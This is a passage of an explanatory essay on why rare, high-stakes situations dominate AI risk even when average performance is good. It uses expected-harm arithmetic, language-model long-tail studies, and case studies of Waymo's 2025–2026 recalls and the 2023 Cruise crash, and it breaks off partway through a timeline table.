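# Rare situations and the risk of high-stakes AI decisions

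## How a good average can hide a large risk

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and their developers mostly train and judge them by their average performance. For many uses that is the right measure. A spam filter that misfiles one message in a thousand is a good spam filter, because one misfiled message does about as much harm as another. But when a system drives a car, reads a scan or manages someone's bank account, a handful of decisions carry most of the possible harm. A system that is right almost every time can still be dangerous if its few errors fall among those decisions. AI safety researchers often make the stronger claim that the errors will tend to fall there, because high-stakes decisions cluster in rare and unfamiliar situations, which learned systems also handle worst.

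Average loss is a system's error score averaged over situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Training minimises it, and most benchmarks report it or something close to it. A rare situation makes up a small share of what a system meets, whether or not its training data contained examples. A novel situation is unlike anything in the training data, so the system has to extrapolate. If a developer collects a thousand training clips of horses on motorways, a horse on a motorway is no longer novel, but it is still rare. The tail is all the rare situations combined, which can be a sizeable share of what a system meets even though each one is a small share. Engineers also speak of edge cases, meaning rare situations that a design did not handle or foresee. The field uses these terms loosely, and Liu and Feng (2022) remarked in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that people often discussed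 the "long-tail challenge" of driverless cars without clearly defining it.

### Counting harm instead of errors

The stakes of a situation are the harm that a wrong decision does in it. Expected harm brings stakes and errors together:

expected harm = Σ (p × e × h)

Expected harm is the sum of p × e × h over every kind of situation, where p is how often the situation occurs, e is the system's error rate in it, and h is the harm per error. The average error rate leaves out h, so it counts every error equally, no matter how much harm it causes.

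Suppose that 99.9% of a system's decisions are routine and 0.1% are rare, with the following rates.

| | Routine | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Harm per error | 1 | 1,000 |
| Errors per million decisions | 999 | 100 |
| Harm per million decisions | 999 | 100,000 |

The average error rate is 0.11%, which would look excellent on most benchmarks, but rare situations account for 9% of the errors and 99% of the expected harm. Halving the routine error rate lowers the average to 0.06% and removes only half a percent of the harm. If the developer halves the rare error rate instead, the average falls only to 0.105%, but almost half of the harm is removed. A developer who sets priorities by the average will therefore start with the routine errors, which cause little of the harm.

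Testing has the same weakness. A random sample of 10,000 decisions would contain about ten rare ones, and more than a third of such samples would contain no errors in rare situations. Srivastava (2026) gives the standard arithmetic for tests without failures in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding when an AI system is fit to deploy. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent trials without a failure; for 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. To test the error rate in rare situations, the tester needs trials from those situations, and would have to sample roughly 299,000 decisions at random to collect 299 of them. Medical imaging researchers use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a good overall score conceals a subgroup that the system handles badly.

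The example depends heavily on the assumed harm of a rare error, though. If a rare error did only as much harm as a routine one, rare situations would account for 9% of the harm, equal to their share of the errors. If it did about 10 times as much, they would account for half. The error rate is a hundred times higher in rare situations, but that alone doesn't make them the main source of harm here, because routine decisions are a thousand times as common. The result depends on whether stakes rise with rarity, which arithmetic cannot establish.

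Expected harm is an average, and risk analysts often want more than that. Srivastava distinguishes expected loss from stressed loss and from tail measures borrowed from finance. Stressed loss is the loss under a stated severe but plausible scenario, with no probability attached. Value at risk is a threshold that losses exceed only with some small chosen probability, and expected shortfall is the average of the losses at or above that threshold. For a single decision in the example, the expected loss is about 0.1, the value at risk at the 99.9% level is 1, and the expected shortfall at the same level is about 92. Value at risk does not reflect the thousand-point errors because it shows where the worst losses begin but not how large they are.

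Analysts can compute such figures only with a defensible distribution of losses, and they know least about the part of that distribution that covers a system's rare failures. Srivastava therefore falls back on stress scenarios where no such distribution exists. In finance, "tail" means the largest losses, while in machine learning it means the least frequent situations. The worry about rare situations is that these two tails are largely the same.

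### What a low average loss rules out

Many learned systems output probabilities, and the usual score for these is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The loss, measured in nats, is 0 if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave one half, and 6.9 if it gave one in a thousand. A model gets the lowest possible average loss by predicting the true probabilities.

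Call a model's distance from that floor δ. It is a weighted average of local gaps, one for each region of situations, with the regions' frequencies as weights. The local gap is the model's misfit in that region, the distance between what it predicts and what is true there. Misfit is never negative, because no prediction beats the true probabilities on average. A region that makes up a share ε of all situations therefore contributes ε times its misfit to δ, and the other regions contribute zero or more. It follows that

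misfit in the region ≤ δ/ε

If a model's average loss is within δ = 0.01 nats of perfect, its loss in a region that comes up with probability ε = 0.001 can be at most 10 nats above perfect. At that limit, the model would give the right answer a probability about 22,000 times too small (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000) throughout the region. This is the worst case. If the error were spread evenly, the rare region would be off by only 0.01 nats. The average loss is the same in both cases, so a low average does not show that the model fits the rare region.

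Recent figures show how small 0.01 is. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, the average log loss of its language models before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses that record to calculate that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If those figures are in nats, 0.01 is more than five months of progress at the old pace and a little over three weeks at the new one. A model that its successor beats by 0.01 was at least 0.01 above the floor, so the example, if anything, understates how far current models are from it.

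Pachocki wants developers to use this loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Both are discussing how to measure how capable models are becoming, and an average is reasonable for that. But it would be poor evidence of how a model behaves in a situation that makes up a thousandth of its work.

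More training lowers δ, but whether it also lowers the misfit in rare regions depends partly on whether the learning problem is realizable, meaning that the model can represent the true process exactly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, describes what can still be guaranteed when the problem is not realizable. Its example is a learner that assigns probabilities to many hypotheses and shifts probability towards whichever predicts best. Even if none of the hypotheses is true, the learner's total log loss will never exceed that of any given hypothesis by more than the logarithm of one over the probability it first assigned to that hypothesis. If that probability was one in a million, the excess over all time is at most 13.8 nats.

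This guarantee is strong for total loss but weak for any single prediction. Suppose two hypotheses agree on every common situation and differ only on a rare one, and the learner initially gives the better hypothesis a probability of one in a million and the other a probability close to one. No amount of data from common situations will change their relative probabilities. When the rare situation arrives, the learner can lose, on a single prediction, the full 13.8 nats that the guarantee allows.

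If the problem is not realizable, some misfit remains however much data the learner gets, and training determines where. A straight line fitted to a gentle curve will stay close to the curve where the data points are dense and diverge from it at the sparse ends. Misfit in a region adds only ε times its size to the average error, so it raises the average least where ε is small. *Embedded Agency* lists other problems that can arise without realizability even when predictions are good on average: probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of a mean may be arbitrarily far off, and the learner may get causal structure wrong. Errors about causal structure matter for decisions because choosing an action requires predicting its effects, often in circumstances that past data did not cover.

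### Why errors gather in the tail

The bound allows large errors in rare situations but gives no reason to expect them. The simplest reason to expect them is that rare situations supply few training examples, so they have little influence on what a model learns. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that the expected adjustment a language model receives from a fact during training is proportional to how often the fact appears. Adjustments from more common material can then overwrite the little that a rare fact contributed.

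Liu and Feng describe the same difficulty statistically for driving. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the training data, the near-misses and crashes, carries useful information about safety. The rest contributes nothing on average but still adds noise. Under an independence assumption, they prove that leaving it out would cut the variance of each training step by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million if one moment in a million is critical. The first remedy they propose is to train only on the critical events. But someone has to define and recognise those events first, and crash records are not enough, since the system also needs examples of crashes narrowly avoided.

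Mobileye makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. A paper by its chief technology officer and chief executive, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), analyses a toy problem in which 90% of examples are of one common kind with two equally correct answers, and the other 10% are divided among many rare kinds with one correct answer each. Each rare example pushes the model in the right direction, so after T training steps the useful signal for a kind with frequency p is proportional to p × T. The common examples push the model in random directions, because either correct answer may turn up, and this noise grows with the square root of T. For the signal to exceed the noise, T has to grow as 1/p². In this toy problem, a situation ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much training, which means the model has to see ten times as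 many examples of it.

This gets worse as the tail gets heavier. In one of the paper's cases, the error falls only as the tenth root of the amount of data, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes ten billion times as much data. The paper is a company's own argument, and it ends by pointing readers to Mobileye's way around the problem. The network it studies has a single hidden layer and learns by plain repetition, with no extra weight on rare cases. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that deeper networks would do worse. The result is best read as describing what happens when a developer only collects more data, and developers have other options.

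Language models provide the best direct measurements. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete it in its original context. It counted as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in different phrasings and in both directions, getting every version right more than half the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. But when the model answered without reasoning first, 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored counted as known, compared with only 63.3% of the rare ones.

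Letting the model reason before it answered raised accuracy by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, shrinking the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Calderon and colleagues find this encouraging, and for overall accuracy it is. But expected harm depends on failure rates, and the ratio between the two failure rates grew. Without reasoning, the model failed on 37% of the rare facts it had stored and 15% of the popular ones; with reasoning, it failed on 17% and 4%. The failure rate for rare facts was a little over twice the rate for popular ones before, and about four times after. So a model can improve everywhere while rare facts make up a growing share of its remaining errors. Page views are only a stand-in for frequency in the training data, and even obscure Wikipedia pages are prominent compared with most of what people know, so the test may understate the difference.

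Accuracy also falls on rarer cases in other tasks. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tested models on writing short biographies and found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was markedly less accurate about people who rarely appear in text. In medicine, Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which openly available models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt contained the relevant signs.

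*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for one class of facts. A model able to generate only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so generating is at least as hard as judging. A model will therefore make errors about facts it has no way to judge, such as birthdays, where no pattern connects a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training can reduce this, for instance by teaching the model to admit that it does not know.

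This argument does not apply to every rare case. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for such errors on facts that appear more than once, or on systematic matters such as arithmetic. Almost all sums of two twelve-digit numbers have never been written down, but a system that has learned to add will get them right. Rarity produces errors when cases have to be learned one by one. The error rate need not rise when a general rule covers the rare case and the system has learned that rule rather than a shortcut that works only on common cases.

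### Four premises and two replies

The argument that rare situations make AI decisions dangerous combines four premises, and the evidence for them is of very uneven quality:

1. Stakes are higher in rare situations than in common ones.
2. Error rates are higher there as well.
3. Adversaries or optimisation make such situations more frequent in use than in training and testing.
4. Nothing catches the errors before they do harm.

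The premise about error rates is the best supported, though it is a tendency with exceptions. The premise about stakes is plausible because people work to keep dangerous situations from becoming common, with guard rails, maintenance schedules and traffic rules, so the remaining danger should lie in unusual combinations that nobody planned for. But the fact that crashes are rare does not mean that rare scenes are likely to end in crashes. Most odd things that a car meets, such as a van painted like a cow, require no unusual response. Liu and Feng define their rare events as the safety-critical ones, so the link between rarity and stakes is true by definition within their framework.

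Testers usually treat frequency, the p in the formula, as fixed, but how often situations occur can change between training or testing and use. This is called distribution shift. If rare situations in the worked example became twice as common, the average error rate would rise only from 0.11% to 0.12%, but the expected harm would almost exactly double. An adversary can cause such a shift deliberately by seeking out situations where a system fails. Optimisation pressure can cause one without anyone intending harm, because selecting the options that score highest on some measure also selects those it wrongly scores high. Such shifts can turn a tolerable risk into a serious one, although the argument does not strictly need this premise, since the other three are enough to make rare situations dangerous at their ordinary frequency.

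Srivastava splits expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. Oversight, meaning people or other systems that check decisions and can correct them in time, mainly reduces the second factor. In the worked example, oversight would have to stop 99 of every 100 errors in rare situations for those situations to do no more harm than routine ones. Srivastava would count human reviewers as a safeguard only after testing them with planted errors at a realistic workload, and would not count reviewers who cannot block or reverse the action.

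One can challenge this argument on either of two premises. The first challenge is that errors in rare situations usually do little harm, so h stays near its routine value and the average is a fair guide. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls the extreme version, in which no small number of decisions matters much, the low-stakes setting. The second accepts that the stakes can be high but holds that oversight catches the errors. Testing the first requires evidence of how much harm rare errors did, while testing the second requires evidence of how many of them someone stopped in time. Driverless cars, breast screening, the game of Go, reward models and language models each allow a check on some of the four premises but not others. For example, road records can show errors and injuries together, whereas Go games can't measure injuries but can show how far a determined opponent can raise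 p.

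## Waymo, 2025–2026: few crashes, repeated failures in rare scenes

Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Federal rules require it to report its crashes and to file a public notice when it recalls software over a safety defect. These records make it possible to compare how often the system fails in rare scenes with how much harm results. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but since September 2025 they have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into freeway lanes closed for roadworks, sometimes after Waymo had installed a fix.

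### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes the cars' crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
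| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These rates include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Over the same distance, human drivers would have been in about 841 more injury crashes. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis run, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Some districts are more dangerous than others, so they weighted each one by how much Waymo drives there. Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even light contact. The researchers corrected for this in the figure for any reported injury, using a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The correction raised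 the reduction from about 74% to 82%. They didn't correct the other two figures, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The benchmark still does not account for the time of day, although driving late at night is riskier. It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it shows that Waymo's cars do better than actual human driving, which is a lower standard than sober, attentive driving. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around a badly placed Waymo and hits a tree. The benchmark excludes freeways, where many of the cars' known errors happened, so it cannot be used to compare them with human drivers there.

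An outside study reached a similar result with older data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four cities. It counted only crashes that a driver would normally have to report to the police, and found 64 in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so the exception may not mean much. Waymo's own figures, which covered 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark.

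Experts outside Waymo broadly accept the direction of these results. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute whom Waymo quotes, thinks the cars now drive enough miles for direct comparisons. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, does not think the current crash reporting system is good enough to monitor a large expansion. About half of all crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so any comparison depends on an estimate of the unreported crashes.

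### What three serious crashes can show

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that over the 220 million miles its cars had driven by the end of March, they had been in 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 94%. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo, compared with 50 for human drivers. The later figures, to the end of June, also imply about three, compared with 58 for human drivers. Judging by the rates for each city, two were in the San Francisco Bay Area and one was in Phoenix. So the cars seem to have driven about 51 million more miles without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about eight. The count may still rise, because Waymo waits for the police report before it classes a crash as serious.

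Three crashes are enough to show a real difference. If the cars' true rate averaged 8.8 such crashes over this distance, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only 2.5%. That puts the reduction at roughly 85% or more, even allowing for luck. But three crashes are too few to show how much of the serious harm comes from rare scenes.

The larger set of injury crashes is slight evidence against the worry about rare situations. Of roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, a common type of crash and the one in which Waymo's advantage is smallest, at 48%. In the crashes so far, much of the harm came from common situations, and other drivers may often have caused it.

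Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Suppose that the fleet has a fatality rate of F per mile and that each mile is an independent trial. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, n has to be so large that a fleet with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of getting that far:

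(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. The same arithmetic requires 299 trials without a failure to show an error rate below 1%. Estimating the fatality rate itself to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes far more driving. The fleet would need to have been in about 96 fatal crashes, because the relative uncertainty in a count is inversely proportional to its square root. At the human rate, that means about 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at Waymo's mid-2026 pace of four million miles a week.

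Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in the first days of July 2026, but the calculation assumes that nobody died over those miles. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, in September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another car then struck him. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the most likely rate is about 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles. That is below the human rate of 1.09, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 2.3, more than twice the human rate. To bring the limit below 1.09, the fleet would need to reach about 578 million miles in total with no further deaths.

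That test is biased against Waymo in one respect. The national rate counts each death once, even if the crash involved several vehicles, and divides the total by the miles driven by all vehicles. Waymo's rate includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars, but divides by Waymo's miles alone. Crashes in the police records involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a comparable human figure would be well above 1.09. Neither of the two deaths in 2025 appears to be the software's fault. But Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do, and a claim about deaths in rare scenes would require far more miles.

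This is part of what Liu and Feng mean by the "curse of rarity". Events that matter for safety are rare, and they involve so many combinations of road, weather and behaviour that they seldom resemble one another. The problem affects testing as much as learning, and it gets worse as the system improves, because a fleet that halves its crash rate must drive twice as far to have the same number of crashes.

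Waymo's serious crashes are now too rare to show quickly whether a software release has made its cars less safe. Waymo's own figures give one serious crash per 90 million miles, or about one every five months at four million miles a week. Two software releases that Waymo named in a recall notice, from August and November 2025, were 11 weeks apart. In 11 weeks, Waymo should expect an average of half a serious crash, or one if a release doubled the rate, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Developers and regulators therefore have to look at errors that did no harm, and the recall notices describe several kinds.

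### School buses and flood water

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too early. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry that October after an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near students who were getting off.

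The rule that a car must wait for a stopped school bus conflicted with the rule that it must not hold up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. Waymo explained the conflict in the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Afterward, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car moved on to get out of the way. Predicting other road users matters on every mile, so such a change could easily improve driving on average while making it worse beside a school bus.

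In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then went past. Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A software recall like this is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and doesn't have to take cars off the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

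The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more incidents. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that cited 19 there, and asked whether the company had stopped driving at the times of day when buses load and unload, as requested. By late January 2026 the district had documented 23, and a spokesperson said the incidents had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026). In one of the later cases, on 12 January, a remote helper wrongly told the car that the bus was not signalling. Five other vehicles also passed that bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal body that investigates transport accidents. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers make the same mistake.

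In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

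Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the fix was incomplete. That doesn't show how much it helped, because the cars have driven much further since the fix than they did before it. The original fault lasted about eight weeks, at roughly two million miles a week. From the fix to the end of June 2026, the fleet drove something like 135 million miles, more than eight times as far. Even if incidents per mile had fallen by four-fifths, most incidents would still have come after the fix.

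Waymo's flood recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles, followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and that the car slowed down but kept going. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. When it filed the recall in May, it was still working on a permanent remedy. Restricting where the cars drive is reasonable when the error rate is hard to measure, but it only makes them encounter floods less often and doesn't improve how they handle them.

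### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive into freeway roadworks. News reports differ on some of the dates, but Waymo's full list in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows 13 such entries on three days. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on.

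Waymo said the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards and too little on staying out of the zone. The company restricted freeway driving, began to install new software on 16 June and returned to the freeways from 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more if a car entered one.

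The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's next recall notice on closed lanes, filed on 19 November, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the notice's count of eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In those last three, cars drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones, even though Waymo had changed the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

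The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incident involving three cars on Route 101 to 5 November. This may be the same incident with a different date or an earlier one that belongs among the eight, but the total is 11 either way.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department also cited an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo briefly drove on the shoulder as it tried to overtake highway police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. When the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo took its cars off freeways everywhere else too. It had allowed freeway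 driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt of the year in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The other recall of 19 November concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The cars sometimes failed to stay stopped when an officer signalled them to. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer instead. Software that has learned to obey traffic lights on millions of ordinary crossings may then have to keep the car stopped at a green light.

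Human drivers meet all of these rare scenes, and Waymo's data very probably contained examples of most. Only a few of the errors look like failures of detection. The cars stopped for the school buses before driving on, and the software detected the flood water. In those cases, and in some of the closed-lane entries, the software weighed one consideration wrongly against another. More examples of school buses might not have helped while a rule about blocking priority vehicles was making the car drive on. This source of error is different from a shortage of training data and in some ways harder to fix, because any change to the software can upset the balance between its rules in a scene that nobody tested.

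### How often the cars entered closed lanes

Waymo's published totals don't separate freeway miles from the rest, so estimating the error rate requires assumptions. The estimates below are based on Waymo's June 2026 figure of four million miles a week on all roads and on two guesses for the freeway share of that distance, 10% and 25%.

| Period in 2026 | Known entries | Miles, all roads | Entries per million miles, all roads | Per million freeway miles, at 10% | Per million freeway miles, at 25% |
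|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April to 9 November | 24 | 122 million | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | 23 million | 0.48 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

These estimates could be too high. The fleet was growing, so the true mileage in the autumn was probably higher. Both periods also end on a day with several entries, and the longer one starts with an entry, which raises the estimates. They could also be too low, because the longer period includes weeks when Waymo had restricted freeway driving, and the notices may not list every entry. In the June notice, Waymo wrote that it had considered "these and other events". Its count in the November notice starts on 1 October, so it may leave out entries from the summer. An estimate of between 0.2 and 0.5 per million miles on all roads seems fair, with the rate on freeways several times higher.

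Based on the autumn figure, the cars entered closed lanes almost as often as they had crashes with any injury (0.67 per million miles), and about 40 times as often as they had serious crashes. Nobody seems to have measured how often people drive into closed freeway lanes, so it is unknown whether the cars do worse than human drivers.

The entries also came in clusters. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day, five on another and three on a third. When a human driver misreads a line of cones, other drivers usually don't, but every Waymo of the same generation runs much the same software, so a closure that causes an error in one car can cause the same error in each car that follows. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when the fleet faced dark traffic lights all over the city after a power cut. So a situation that is rare over a year can produce many errors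 in one evening.

### How much the errors cost

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, and it described none in its notice about the 13 in the spring. None of the 12 school-bus citations in the recall notice involved a collision, and the car in the flood was empty. This evidence seems to support the low-stakes reply, because the cars made dozens of serious-looking errors in rare scenes and almost no harm followed.

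The crash record supports the same reply more generally. Unlike an average error rate, an injury crash rate weights errors roughly by the harm they did. The 271 million miles include whatever rare scenes the cars met, known and unknown, so the injury rate would be higher if many people had been hurt in them. On 23 January 2026, for instance, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA. That crash belongs in the same statistics as a collision at a traffic light.

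The closed-lane entries allow a rough check on this reassurance. Let q be the chance that an entry leads to a serious injury or a death. At the autumn rate of 0.48 entries per million miles, closed-lane entries would have added 0.48 × q serious crashes per million miles. Waymo has about 0.20 fewer serious crashes per million miles than human drivers, so q would have to exceed 40% for closed lanes alone to cancel that advantage. The evidence rules that out, because 24 entries caused no serious injury, and the chance of that would be below 5% even if q were only 12%. The entries came in clusters and so were not independent, but counting each day as a single trial still gives up to 12 trials and raises the limit on q only to about 22%.

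Much smaller values of q would still matter. Waymo's own rate of serious crashes is only about 0.011 per million miles, and a q of 2.3% would double it. Ruling that out would take about 130 entries without a serious injury, far more than the 24 on record. The record is therefore enough to show that these errors did not make the cars more dangerous than human drivers, but not that they were a minor part of the remaining danger. Even the first conclusion is somewhat less secure than the arithmetic suggests, because the human benchmark excludes freeways, where speeds are higher and an accident in a construction zone could hit several workers at once.

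A crash rate does not count near misses. Wilkins recounts that in May a couple in San Francisco found their taxi accelerating through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. If no one was hurt, that ride added its miles to the total and nothing to the crash count, just as an uneventful ride would. But the taxi could have hit a worker standing in the wrong place. The same is true of the car that passed near the students in Atlanta. A school bus stops in traffic because a child may step out, and driving past it usually harms no one but occasionally kills someone. We should therefore expect to see a few dozen harmless passes whether the average harm is trivial or large.

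The record also reflects the restrictions that Waymo and the regulators placed on the cars. Waymo kept them off freeways for part of the spring and early summer, and away from fast roads that might flood. These measures reduced the number of dangerous situations and partly explain the low harm. We can't tell from the record what would have happened without the restrictions.

The fleet is also driving more, up from about two million miles a week in late 2025 to four million by June 2026. At the autumn rate of errors, four million miles a week would produce about two closed-lane entries a week, and the 130 needed for the test above would accumulate in a little over a year. Waymo could not run that test on purpose. The public also might not judge the result by averages. One crash in October 2023 was enough to take the cars of Cruise, a rival company, off the road.

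Waymo answered the freeway ban by stressing that nobody was hurt in the incidents near the construction site on Route 101. The department based its case on the harm to be expected, given how often the cars drove into places where people were working. With so few incidents, the lack of injuries is little evidence of how much harm to expect, and the department had to act without a good estimate of q. The cars had kept entering such places after two software changes, so barring them until Waymo could show an improvement was defensible, even though they had a better safety record on ordinary streets than the drivers who replaced them.

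## Cruise, October 2023: a safety manoeuvre that was wrong for the situation

Waymo's errors in rare scenes have so far hurt almost nobody, but an error by Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, had serious consequences. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then dragged her 20 feet while performing a manoeuvre meant to make crash scenes safer. She survived with severe injuries.

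Few AI failures have such a detailed public record. Cruise (2024) released two reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined them into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Cruise paid for both reports and blacked out much of Exponent's. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The findings against Cruise are therefore easier to trust than those in its favour.

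### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. Both set off when the light turned green, and the pedestrian then started to cross ahead of them. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal |
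| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops, because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
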